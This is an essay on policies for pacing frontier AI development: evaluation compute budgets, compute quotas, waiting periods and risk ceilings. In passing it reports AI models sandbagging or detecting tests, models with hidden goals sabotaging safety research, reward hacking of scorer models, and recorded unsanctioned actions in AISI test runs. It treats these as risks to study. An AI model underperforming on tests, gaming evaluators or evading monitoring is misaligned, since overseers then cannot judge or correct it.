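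*When training AI, we should escalate the frequency of capability tests*, a 2023 forum post by Hauke Hillebrandt, suggests a way to catch sudden jumps in capability early. A developer using a new algorithm or dataset would pause the run and test the model when it had used far less compute than the previous frontier model. If the partly trained model were already much better than its predecessor, the developer could stop before it improved further. This seems sensible, but it specifies only when to test, so a company could run every test on schedule while giving the model too few tokens to show what it can do.

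### Giving evaluators adequate compute

A second kind of rule requires an adequate evaluation budget without specifying an amount. The European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI takes this approach, as did Anthropic's October 2024 revision, which required testers to match the effort the company would expect from potential adversaries. That is the right comparison for misuse, but the developer itself must estimate what a hostile state or a criminal group would spend.

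AISI is working on a standard that depends less on guesswork, which it calls a minimum informative budget. Evaluators would keep increasing the token budget until the model stops solving harder tasks. McFadyen and colleagues test whether a score has levelled off by subtracting the score at half the budget from the score at the full budget, then dividing by log₁₀ 2 (about 0.3) to get the gain per tenfold increase in tokens. They call the remaining growth weak if this gain is below 1 point. If a model scores 60% with 5 million tokens and 62% with 10 million, the gain is about 6.6 points, so 62% would be only a lower bound on what the model can do.

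A regulator could require developers to keep doubling the budget until growth is weak, but this might continue for a long time. On TerminalBench and the capture-the-flag tasks, every model tested was still above the 1-point line at the cap. The number of tokens needed for a success also rises steeply with the length of the task. AISI estimates thousands of tokens for work that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. It is looking for ways to predict the results of large-budget runs from smaller ones. Until those exist, a rule that requires adequate testing needs either a budget limit or someone who can decide that the developer has done enough.

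### Spending a fixed share of training compute

A fixed ratio of evaluation compute to training compute would determine in advance how much compute a developer uses for evaluation. Nobody appears to have proposed a specific ratio as a rule for frontier developers, so the companies' critics have had none to endorse. Such a ratio would be separate from any quota for safety research. According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), safety research competes for chips with serving customers and building stronger models.

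The nearest precedent is a 1% figure in Anthropic's 2023 policy. The policy counted a model as dangerous if it could do certain things immediately, or after further work costing less than 1% of the total training cost, such as extra training on the task or better tools. Testers had to allow for that much further work, but Anthropic did not have to spend 1% on running tests. Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024, along with the buffer, saying that specific methods can become outdated.

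Suppose a law required developers to use at least 1% as much compute to evaluate a model as they used to train it. A company that trained a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have to use 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for evaluation. If the model uses one trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) for each token, at 2 FLOP per parameter, generating each token takes 2 × 10¹² FLOP. The required compute would therefore be enough to generate about 2.5 trillion tokens. The true figure would be somewhat lower, since handling long texts takes extra computation.

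That is a lot of testing by current standards. The caps in McFadyen and colleagues' five main benchmarks add up to at most about 55 billion tokens per model, so the company could run the whole set about 45 times. It could also make 2,500 attempts of 1 billion tokens each, the most that one model used on MirrorCode, a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. But the budget allows much less testing per version if it also has to cover partly trained versions. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* gives the example of Pythia, a family of research models released with 154 saved versions of each model. If our invented company tested that many versions equally, each would get about 16 billion tokens, less than a third of the 55 billion that AISI's caps allowed.

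A fixed ratio of evaluation compute to training compute also scales poorly in one respect: a larger model gets no more test tokens unless it is trained on more text. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token of training text, compared with 2 for running the model. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes 6ND FLOP. Dividing a share r of that by 2N FLOP per test token gives 3rD test tokens, which does not depend on N. A 1% ratio thus allows test tokens equal to 3% of the training text. If a company makes its next model ten times larger and trains it on the same text, evaluation compute rises tenfold, but the number of test tokens stays the same. (The rule of thumb does not cover reinforcement learning, which uses compute differently.) AISI's results suggest that more capable models need more tokens to show what they can do, so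 a fixed ratio could allow too few tokens for the models that most need testing.

Tying evaluation compute to training compute has another weakness too, which is that training compute is only loosely linked to capability. Epoch AI points out in *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* that not all training compute contributes equally. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, discusses in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* the concern that developers may improve a model considerably without using more training compute. If a company learned to train an equally capable model with half the compute, a fixed ratio would also halve the compute required for testing. Using effective compute would avoid this, but outsiders would have to trust the company's estimate of its own algorithmic progress.

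The best argument for a ratio is that raw compute is easier to check. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, note that outsiders can verify a model's training compute, whereas verifying its capabilities may require running the tests again. They too would use compute as a first filter for deciding which models need scrutiny. Under a ratio, it would also determine the amount of testing. A regulator could calculate that amount before training began and inspect the records afterwards, and a company rushing to release could not save time by testing less. The rule would also give outside testers a claim to use the developer's computers. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, 2.5 trillion tokens would cost $25 million, and a donation-funded group such as METR could hardly pay that for each new model.

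### What a larger budget can't fix

A ratio guarantees that a company puts compute into evaluation, but the company could meet it by running an easy test a thousand times. Even on hard tests, extra tokens sometimes don't help. When models got no feedback in McFadyen and colleagues' study, more than nine in ten attempts on four of the five benchmarks ended before the tokens ran out because the model kept repeating the same answer.

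Results also depend on how testers divide the budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting the largest budget into ten short attempts instead of one long one raised the average success rate from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath it barely helped on average, and three of the newest models did worse. Two companies could therefore use the same 1% on the same benchmark and get quite different results, and a company that wanted a low score could choose the split that produced one. Any ratio would need rules about method to prevent this. Some tests hardly depend on compute. The laboratory trial that Anthropic supported to resolve its doubts about biological weapons needed people, equipment and months of work.

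*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) identifies two premises behind many arguments that a system is safe. The first is that a model that doesn't show an ability in tests probably can't use it to cause harm. The second is that testers will see early forms of a dangerous ability before the full version appears. More compute for testing makes both premises more plausible when the model performs as well as it can, but neither holds if the model hides what it can do.

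Heim and Koessler warn that companies, or deceptive models themselves, could deliberately underperform on tests (sandbagging). In the earlier arithmetic, such a model succeeds at 0% of break-ins during tests, whatever its real ability, so the chance of seeing a success is 1 − 1ⁿ, or zero for any number of attempts. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that testers found GPT-6 Astra could tell around half the time that it was being tested. A model that recognises a test may not cheat on it, but its good behaviour in tests becomes weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, and repeating the tests doesn't fix this.

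People who favour using more compute for evaluation have a partial reply, because testers can use it to change the model as well as to run it. Anthropic's 2023 policy said that extra training costing less than 1% of the original could almost certainly remove a model's learned refusals, so testers can see what the model is able to do. This works well on a model that refuses openly, but it is less reassuring with one that deceives its testers. The policy also said that a more advanced model might be aware enough to hide its abilities under some kinds of testing.

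*The Sweet Lesson*, a forum essay, argues for a more ambitious reply, which is to design safety methods that become more reliable as they use more compute. Its title alludes to the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", that general methods which exploit growing computing power tend to beat those built on human expertise. The essay concludes that AI safety methods should exploit growing computing power too. It describes the kind of test for which a ratio would make most sense, though it doesn't suggest one.

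One of the essay's examples is AI control, which studies how to use a model safely even if it may be working against its developer. One team tries to make a model cause harm undetected and another tries to stop it, and the longer they play, the better the estimate of how often such a plot would succeed. Another example is debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a judge, and a longer debate should give more confidence that honesty wins. The essay also cites AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a guardrail that estimates the probability of catastrophe more accurately the longer it computes.

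The essay acknowledges that all this depends on what the method approaches as compute grows. If that ideal limit is unsafe, more compute only brings the method closer to it. One commenter asked what was new, since researchers already describe such work as "scalable". The reply was that "scalable" in "scalable oversight" refers to supervising systems more capable than humans, and that improving with compute has usually been an unstated hope rather than a requirement.

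Another commenter added a method that improves with compute but has a known failure. Developers commonly train a model to get high scores from a second model, which stands in for human judgement. With more training the score keeps rising, but the true quality of the answers eventually falls because the first model has learned to exploit the scorer's mistakes. The commenter cited research in which a larger scoring model reduced the gap between score and quality. This supports a narrower form of the essay's argument, that extra compute helps if enough of it goes into the model that does the checking. A ratio between total evaluation and training compute would leave the developer to decide how much goes there.

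## The AI Futures Project's compute quotas and risk ceiling

A rule about evaluation compute leaves a company free to use the rest of its compute as it likes. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) proposes limits on the rest as well. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. Its post followed an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The post offers four options, with figures that the group gives as examples:

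- a temporary pause, during which all of a company's compute serves outside customers;
- quotas that reserve at least 70% of compute for outside customers and 25% for published safety research;
- a rule that only models trained at least nine months earlier may help with AI research;
- a ceiling on the existential risk a company may cause, such as 1% a month.

The group would begin with the pause, which needs the least preparation, then adopt either the quotas or the nine-month rule, and work towards the risk ceiling, which it thinks would be best if done well. It wrote the post in about a week, calls the proposals tentative and hopes to have a better-tested version within months.

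The group is confident that strict limits would be worthwhile once companies reach a stage it calls Automated Coder, when they would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median estimates of when this will happen range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about imposing strict limits now but agree on trying moderate ones.

They also believe that the US government could already require companies to slow down, though some options might need Congress. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's post objected that no existing statute mentions compute allocation, and that a new law and the rules under it would take four to six years. Another replied that Congress has passed emergency bills within days. If both are right, the options would probably have to wait for an emergency.

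### A pause in which only customers use compute

Under the pause, a company must allocate 100% of its compute to external inference and leave idle whatever its customers don't need. It can't train new models, even for its own staff, but it can still earn money from existing ones.

This is the easiest option to check, because auditors only have to establish that the company isn't using any compute to train or improve a model. They don't have to decide which research is acceptable. The group thinks staff interviews, whistleblower protection and harsh penalties might be enough, though it would prefer auditors inside the company with the same access as a privileged employee.

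A company could cheat by having a friendly outside firm pose as a customer, use the model to produce training data, filter it and send it back for use after the pause. The group would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on data from their customers. Some progress would continue legally, since engineers could still find more efficient ways to run existing models.

The company's stock of chips may also grow during the pause, so it could restart with more compute than it had before. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, finds in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) that this could reduce the danger. He modelled the four options using the group's estimates and some assumptions of his own. In his model, part of the danger comes from running an AI system of a given ability and grows with every month of use. The rest comes from each step to a stronger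 system, however long the step takes.

In this model, a year's pause at the Automated Coder stage lowers the chance of catastrophe by almost 5 percentage points, even if nobody learns anything about safety in the meantime. The risk falls because the company later has more compute and passes faster through the stages at which its models are most dangerous to run. A pause that begins more than about 13 months after the Automated Coder stage raises the risk, because the company spends the year running a model that is already dangerous. The benefit of an early pause depends on the assumption that a fast step is no more dangerous than a slow one. Critics of pauses doubt this, and Gan acknowledges that a hurried catch-up could add risk if they are right.

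### What the quotas leave for capability research

Reserving 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research leaves 5% for capability research, which includes training stronger models and finding better ways to build them. The AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research will also advance capabilities, by the same amount as spending another 5% of compute on capability research. Capabilities therefore advance as if capability research had 10% of the company's compute.

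Gan's model roughly estimates how much time this would add. It covers the takeoff, the group's term for the period from Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group expects the takeoff to last 18 months if nobody slows down. The model assumes that a company normally devotes 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers, that its compute doubles every six months, and that quadrupling the compute for capability research doubles the speed of that research. If capability research gets x% of compute, the takeoff lasts 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 × √(50/x)) months.

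The formula gives 18 months at the usual 50%, about 28 months at 10%, and about 33 months at 5%. The difference matters because the group estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if US companies stopped. On these assumptions, the quotas delay the end of the takeoff by 10 months, which is within that year only because safety research also speeds up capabilities. Without this spillover, the delay would be 15 months.

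Fixed percentages also slow companies mostly in the early stages. The AI Futures Project considers this a serious weakness, because it thinks the later stages are more dangerous and that smarter AI systems will be available then to help with safety research. It would have the government measure the capabilities of internal models and adjust the quotas accordingly.

To enforce the quotas, auditors would check that the compute reported as external inference serves outside customers, and that the company isn't training on what its customers produce. The trick with the friendly customer would work here too. To keep the quotas from tightening, a company could also train its models to do badly on the government's tests. The group thinks auditors could probably detect this by giving the models extra training on AI research tasks and having other AI systems search the company's records for signs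 of the deception.

The proposal depends on auditors gaining and keeping access to AI companies. A reader of the post pointed out that the only working example of employee-level access, METR's at Anthropic, is voluntary. A company could withdraw such access just as an audit was about to restrict its training. Another reader contrasted this with banking, where examiners have a legal right of entry. The quotas would need a similar right, and the reliance on voluntary access is a stronger objection to them than any of the technical ones.

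### Publication as an answer to mislabelled research

It is hard to define which research counts toward the safety quota. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, may make it both safer and more useful. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability work, and companies know far more about their own projects than any regulator could. A company could therefore meet the 25% quota by labeling capability research as safety research.

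The group's answer is to make companies publish the research, so that auditors don't have to classify it. A company that used its safety quota for capability research would pay for all the compute and share the benefits with every competitor. Auditors would have complete records of the work and would mainly check that the company had published its results and code. The company could withhold some code with prior approval, for instance if it revealed how a model is built, and researchers could ask for further exceptions. Auditors would be instructed to make sure that any progress on capabilities was published. A company could also meet the quota by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits.

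The group would start the quota at around 5%, low enough to be tolerable even if companies spent all of it on capabilities, and raise it to 25% once the arrangement seemed to produce more safety than capability progress.

This is a clever way to change companies' incentives, but the research could still do harm. If a safety team happens to find a faster way to train models, publication gives it to everyone, including the Chinese companies the US is trying to stay ahead of. Publication may also make the research less useful, because companies would be reluctant to use their best code in experiments they had to publish, and safety researchers might then study systems unlike the ones that matter. The group acknowledges this trade-off and isn't sure how much publication to require. Its fallback is to keep the research private and have auditors judge whether it is really about safety and how much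 the company could gain from it, which brings back the original difficulty.

In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz liked the idea of a minimum for safety research but saw "obvious problems" in defining it. He was more interested in the risk ceiling.

### How 25% compares with earlier promises

The group's 25% and earlier figures for safety research are percentages of different things, although they sound similar. The table uses figures collected in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, a companion to Gan's paper on risk ceilings.

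| Source of the figure | Share for safety | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pledge, July 2023 | 20% | Compute OpenAI had secured by then, over four years |
| Bengio, Hinton and others, 2024 | At least a third | AI research and development budgets (including work on ethical use) |
| Anthropic's own estimate, one week in 2026 | About 6% | Research compute |
| AI Futures Project's quota, August 2026 | 25% | All compute |

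OpenAI made its pledge to a new team that was supposed to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It dissolved the team in May 2024, less than a year later, after both leaders had resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, said publicly that the team had been struggling for compute. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received the promised share.

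Even if OpenAI had kept its pledge, the promised compute would have become a smaller share of the company's total. If compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's model, the amount secured by July 2023 would be a sixteenth of the total two years later, and 20% of that is just over 1% of the new total. A quota set as a percentage of current compute, such as the AI Futures Project's, grows as the company's compute grows.

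A group of leading researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, made the call for a third in the journal *Science*. The company in Gan's model uses 55% of its compute for both kinds of research, so a third of that would be about 18% of all its compute. The AI Futures Project's quotas would give safety 25% of all compute, or five-sixths of the 30% that goes to research rather than to customers.

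No company is near that. Anthropic's 6% comes from employees' rough labels for a single week. Paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, according to the registration statement for its stock market listing. Anthropic would have to hand over a large part of its research compute to reach the 70% quota, even if free users counted towards it. It would probably find customers for that compute, since demand has historically exceeded its capacity, according to the same statement.

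### Who should give up compute for safety

The AI Futures Project's quotas would take all the additional compute for safety research from capability research, and customers would also get more compute than before. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* considers whether the additional compute for safety research should come from customers' share instead.

The paper uses the same imaginary company and adopts the AI Futures Project's 18-month takeoff and 75% chance of catastrophe. A regulator wants to reduce that chance without delaying any stage of development by more than 12 months or depriving customers of more than 11.5% of the value they would have received during the takeoff. In the model, this value is proportional to the square root of the compute serving customers. The regulator can therefore cut customers' share of compute from 45% to 35.2%, since 1 − √(35.2/45)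 is about 11.5%.

The model also assumes that safety research has diminishing returns. When a company devotes 5% of its compute to safety, half of what it learns about safety comes from sources that need no dedicated compute, such as watching its models in use. The other half grows with the square root of the share of compute devoted to safety. At a share of s per cent, the company learns ½ + ½√(s/5) times as fast as it does at 5%, so raising the share from 5% to 25% speeds up learning by only about 60%.

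If the compute for safety research comes from customers, development stays on schedule, but customers lose service during the takeoff. Taking it from capability research delays every later stage. This gives safety researchers more time before each new danger, but the company also runs each model for longer, and customers wait for the better models. Delay hurts customers most if the end of the takeoff would free a lot of compute for them. Gan therefore finds that customers are the better source if they will be able to use more than 63.5% of the company's compute once the takeoff is over. Below that threshold, some of the compute should come from capability research too.

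When customers are paying, a constant safety share of 14.8% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 58%. Starting safety research at more than a third of compute and letting it fall back to 5% by the midpoint lowers the chance to 51%, because knowledge gained early protects against everything that comes later. Cutting capability research as well lowers the chance by less than 1 more percentage point.

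This seems to count against the AI Futures Project's quotas, but the threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If capability research normally takes more than 64% of compute instead of 50%, it becomes the better place to take compute from, whatever customers can use, because losing a little causes less delay. At Anthropic, at least 73% of compute spending in early 2026 went to something other than paying customers. That figure includes free users and safety work, so it doesn't settle whether capability research took more than 64%, but the paper concludes from those accounts that the compute should come from capability research. Capability research also becomes the better source if the regulator may deprive customers of more than about 30% of the value instead of 11.5%.

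The result is more useful for identifying what matters than for choosing a percentage, because the 75% is the AI Futures Project's example and nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the danger. Gan tried 13 versions of how safety research might work, with the regulator choosing fixed shares before knowing which was true. Not knowing added at most 0.15 percentage points of risk in the ten versions without spillover into capabilities, but up to 5.9 points in those with it. This bears directly on the dispute about labels because, if it is right, regulators setting a quota should worry less about how productive safety research is and more about how much of it is really capability research.

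### Allowing only older models to do AI research

The nine-month rule restricts which models may help with AI research but doesn't change how compute is divided. Under the rule, the Anthropic research model that finished training in July 2026 couldn't have started work on its successors until April 2027. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days has a similar purpose but is much shorter.

The AI Futures Project sees several advantages in the rule. A new model with hidden goals could not immediately sabotage research or pass those goals on to the next model. The public would probably get each model before the company's researchers could use it, which would give society more time to react. The rule would also have the most effect when AI is improving fast, because a nine-month-old model would then be far behind the newest one. People who doubt that AI will soon improve itself rapidly might accept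 the rule, since they would expect it to be a small burden.

Auditors would have to decide whether a model's work was helping with AI research. This is difficult when most of the work is programming, because the same model might fix bugs in both billing and training software, and a company could describe the training work as billing work. The group would like to exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if companies exploited them. It also suggests combining the rule with a published safety quota and banning AI-assisted safety research outside the quota, so that a company couldn't get around the rule by labeling other work as safety research.

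Companies could also cheat on the date when training ends. One reader pointed out in the comments that this date is hard to determine because developers keep adjusting models after the main run. A company could declare a model finished, keep improving it during the nine-month wait, and then use what is really a new model. A workable rule would have to restart the wait after any substantial change and define "substantial". The same reader worried that companies would accumulate stronger models without learning from practical use whether their safety methods worked.

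Gan's model is less favourable to this rule than to the quotas. Delaying the takeoff by a year required a lag of 21 months rather than nine. If safety research achieves nothing, that lag raises the chance of catastrophe by about 17 percentage points, compared with about 5 for quotas that cause the same delay. The rule adds time mainly near the end, when the models in use are most dangerous. The AI Futures Project would reply that safety research also achieves most near the end. If Gan's model allows for that, the lag can reduce the risk considerably, so the case for the rule depends on whether stronger models make safety research more productive.

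### A ceiling on existential risk

The AI Futures Project's preferred option limits risk directly, while the other three limit what it regards as proxies for risk. The government would appoint several independent assessors with employee-level access to each company. They would estimate the chance that the company's operations over a coming period would lead to an irreversible AI takeover, and the government would combine their estimates using the same weights for every company.

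Suppose three equally weighted assessors put next month's risk at 0.4%, 0.8% and 2%. The average is 1.07%, so a company with a ceiling of 1% must act to reduce the risk. If the most worried assessor had said 1.7%, the average would have been 0.97% and the company could have carried on.

The company could reduce the risk however it liked, such as by slowing down, withdrawing a model that had tried to deceive its developers, paying for more monitoring, or switching to a less efficient design whose reasoning people can read. A company with a convincing safety case (a structured argument that its plans are safe) could go ahead at full speed. The best argument for the ceiling is that quotas give companies much less reason to do any of this.

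The 1% figure comes from an example. The group supposes that assessors expect a 75% chance of takeover during an 18-month takeoff at full speed, and that the ceiling could reduce it to around 40% while keeping the US ahead of China. Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months. If each carries a 1% risk, the chance of avoiding a takeover throughout is 0.99⁵⁴, or about 58%, so the total risk is about 42%, close to the group's 40%. By the same calculation, a total risk of 75% corresponds to about 2.5% per company per month.

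The example assumes an 18-month takeoff, but a ceiling that makes companies slow down would lengthen it. If the takeoff lasted 30 months, a risk of 1% a month for each of three companies would add up to about 60%. The total stays near 40% only if the takeoff remains short or companies spend much of it well below the ceiling. The group expects the early months to be safer than average and would set the monthly maximum above 1% to allow for riskier months later, which makes the total even harder to predict. Gan suggests that a budget for the whole period would limit the total directly.

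The group compares its figure with the standard in aviation, where the US regulator allows at most a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. A 1% risk spread over the roughly 730 hours in a month is about 14,000 times as high per hour, for an outcome that could include human extinction. The group calls the threshold "enormously high" but doesn't propose a lower one because it thinks that even 1% might be extremely difficult to achieve when AI is improving so quickly. Companies might need to have plans ready for a training run that produces a more capable model than expected, or for catching a model as it tries to get unmonitored access to a data centre.

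A company's best way to cheat would be to influence the assessors. It could hide worrying evidence, argue every estimate down or press the government to appoint optimists. The group concedes that building an institution that can resist such pressure is difficult, and that a badly run ceiling might displace rules that are harder to game. A government could also abuse the system by having assessors declare that a company it disliked was too dangerous. Such bias would be hard to prove, whereas a quota is the same for everyone. The ceiling may also reward companies for keeping next month's risk low while they neglect research that would take several years to produce benefits.

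What the assessors would be estimating is also somewhat unclear, because a takeover might happen gradually. One could date it to when a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's own data centre, or to the death of a billion people. The earlier point is vague and people may not agree on it, but by the later one governments might have lost the power to intervene.

The group itself raises most of these serious doubts. The most basic is whether anyone can make the estimates. The group notes that METR's published assessment of risks at AI companies contains no numerical estimates. In the group's example, the ceiling's whole benefit lies in the difference between about 2.5% and 1% a month, and nobody has shown that assessors can tell the two apart. Until they can, the ceiling would mainly force companies to explain themselves to well-informed outsiders, which would be valuable but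 doesn't require a number.

### Keeping to both the ceiling and the deadline

The ceiling also has to be compatible with the year the US is supposed to have before China catches up, and Gan works out when a government could promise both. In Gan's model, the ceiling is 4.9% a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each, a little looser than the AI Futures Project's example. Without any safety research, the danger from just running the most advanced AI model would be 57 times the ceiling by the end of the takeoff, so safety research has to halve the danger almost six times to meet the ceiling.

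Gan fits the speed of safety research to the AI Futures Project's guess that a ceiling could reduce the risk from 75% to 40%. At that speed, a company using all its compute for safety would need 2.9 months for each halving, or 17.2 months in total. It has 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted year of delay. Since 17.2/30 is about 0.57, no policy can meet both promises if safety research is less than about 57% as productive as assumed.

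A policy that does keep both requires safety research to be at least 69% as productive as assumed. For the first year, the company uses all its compute for safety research. By then its compute has quadrupled, so it can develop new models at the original pace with 12.5% of its compute instead of 50%, and use the rest for safety. At 69% productivity, this leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. But customers get nothing for 30 months, and it is unclear who would pay for the chips. If the government could be sure that safety research was as productive as assumed, the company could stop development for seven and a half months and serve some customers afterwards. Customers would still lose about half the value of the first two years.

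The calculation is also relevant to the AI Futures Project's preference for slowing down late. In Gan's basic scenario, a year's pause devoted to safety research works best at the very beginning, when it lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. The best time moves substantially later, to about nine months in, only if safety research becomes three times as productive during the takeoff and half of what researchers learn early on stops applying to later models. Even then, waiting lowers the chance of catastrophe by only 3 percentage points, from 30% to 27%.

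## Waiting periods proposed by Anthropic's and OpenAI's leaders

On 30 November 2026 the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI each proposed rules that would slow their own companies. Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an outline for a US law that includes a rule like the AI Futures Project's nine-month rule, but shorter. A few hours later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed limits that AI companies would agree on among themselves.

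Amodei's first essay, in September, proposed three steps: independent evaluators inside every frontier company, common standards and speed limits among companies in democratic countries, and agreements with authoritarian governments where possible. In it, he wrote that pacing meant taking enough time to make models safe and having outsiders confirm that they were, while training and technical progress continued. His November essay gives figures for part of this proposal.

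### The five principles

Amodei wants a frontier AI law to contain at least five elements:

- **Risk assessments.** A company assesses the risks before it trains a new frontier model or uses one internally, and it publicly discloses serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. They also try to break through the company's protection of its weights and trade secrets.
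- **Embedded evaluators.** Independent assessors work inside the company with access close to an employee's, much as supervisors do at some banks.
- **A speed limit on RSI.** A new model has to wait 60 to 90 days before it may help build a more capable one, and a qualified agency can extend the wait.
- **Pacing the frontier.** A company has to meet safety standards before it makes its models more capable.

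The details of the first two come from a summary in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a post on a conservative blog that opposes the plan. In June, Amodei had already called for mandatory testing and a power to block models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can add to. He also thinks that complying with the federal rules should not protect a company from lawsuits.

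The last two principles are safety bars. The other three mostly provide what a regulator needs to apply those bars, although the second also includes the power to block a model.

### How the waiting period works as a control rod

Amodei compares his waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). In a reactor, each atom that splits releases neutrons, which can split more atoms. Control rods absorb some of the neutrons, so the reaction continues at a steady rate instead of speeding up uncontrollably.

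He fears a runaway cycle in which a company uses each new model to speed up research, so the next model arrives sooner and speeds up research even more. Eventually the rounds could become so short that nobody has time to examine one model before it has helped build another. A fixed wait sets a minimum length for every round, however fast the research becomes.

If the first generation takes 120 days and each later one takes half as long as the one before, ten generations, or in theory any number, would take less than 240 days. Adding a 60-day wait to each generation would extend the total for ten to about 840 days, and a 90-day wait would extend it to about 1,140. Anthropic's own 14-day wait would extend it to only about 380.

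This example assumes that research stops during each wait. In practice, people and older models would continue working, so the delay would be smaller. The wait would still limit how quickly gains can build on one another. If each model helps build the next, a 60-day wait would allow about six successive models in a year, compared with 26 for a 14-day wait.

Like the nine-month rule, the wait is supposed to give people time to find any hidden goals in a new model before it influences its successor.

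The comparison with a control rod is inaccurate in one respect. A control rod reduces how many further reactions each reaction sets off, whereas a waiting period only delays the next model, without limiting how much stronger it is than the last. A company that has to wait after every model might even prefer fewer models with bigger jumps between them, which would give its testers less experience with the intermediate stages.

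How much a wait would slow a company also depends on how much of its progress comes from its newest models. METR estimated that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the recent speed-up at Anthropic. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributes his company's acceleration in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and less to automation, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). If both are right, the same wait would slow Anthropic more than OpenAI.

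### What the exemption for safety research leaves open

The effect of Anthropic's 14-day waiting period depends heavily on how AI research is defined. During the wait, the company will not use a new model for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", but it may use the model for alignment, security and other safety work. Some exemption is necessary because nobody can study a model without running it, and the newest model may also be the best available assistant for safety research.

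The word "aimed" means that the exemption depends on the purpose of the work, regardless of its effect. This raises the same labelling problem as a quota for safety research. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, an essay by a programmer who works with AI agents every day, points out that Anthropic decides where safety work ends and capability work begins. A law could give that decision to the embedded evaluators. It could also follow the AI Futures Project's idea and require companies to publish whatever a new model produces under the exemption.

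The exemption also conflicts with one purpose of the wait. A model with hidden goals could do great harm in safety research, where it might sabotage the tests that would expose it. A stricter rule would let people test the new model during the wait but allow only older models to help them.

Companies could also get around a loosely written law without using the exemption. Anthropic's proposed waiting period starts when training ends, so a company could put a partly trained version of the model to work before then. It could also train an older model on the new model's answers and have the older model do the research.

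### Safety standards tied to capability

In addition to the waiting period, which limits how often models can improve one another, the fifth principle limits how far they can advance. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes it as mandatory safety thresholds for companies to meet before advancing their models further. A company would have to demonstrate better safety to cross each level of capability, and a qualified agency would set the threshold values.

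In a hypothetical case, an agency requires any model able to do a month of AI research unsupervised to have monitoring that catches at least 99 of 100 staged sabotage attempts. A company's best model is just short of that ability, and the company's monitoring catches 95. The company could keep selling the model, but it couldn't train a stronger one until its monitoring improved.

The second principle would let the government enforce such a standard. According to Hot Air, the government could block a model's training, use inside the company or release if the model posed an unacceptable risk, subject to a defined administrative process.

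If a company may keep training until the agency proves the risk is unacceptable, it may finish the model before the administrative process ends. If the company needs approval first, an understaffed agency could delay every company for reasons unrelated to safety.

A more basic objection is that somebody has to judge each model, and nobody can yet do this reliably. Testers can find common behaviour. In late July AISI recorded unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, according to Freedom Bunker, and most of those actions were by Anthropic's Mythos 5. But if a model misbehaved only once in 10,000 runs, testers would have about a 1% chance of seeing it in 122 runs, while a company that ran the model millions of times would see it hundreds of times. Models that can detect when they are being tested are even harder to judge.

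The best argument for a fixed waiting period is that it avoids this problem, because anyone can check whether 90 days have passed. The agency's power to extend the wait brings the problem back, because the agency would need grounds for deciding that a model isn't ready. Without that power, though, the wait would end on schedule even if testers had found something alarming on the last day. An extension that lasts until the company has fixed a named fault would be easier to defend than one based on a general impression of risk.

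### What Anthropic has already done

Amodei presents Anthropic's measures as first steps towards following these principles voluntarily. They fit his theory of a "race to the top", in which good practices spread because they attract staff and customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. He also acknowledges that the leading company has the most influence over the others but speeds up the whole field by staying ahead.

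Anthropic's biggest sacrifice is probably its delay of at least six weeks in pre-training its next model. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment. In the meantime, The Straits Times reports, it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It has also moved dozens of technical staff from capability research to alignment and security, and more than 100 others will follow. Its most sensitive models now run on locked-down computing clusters.

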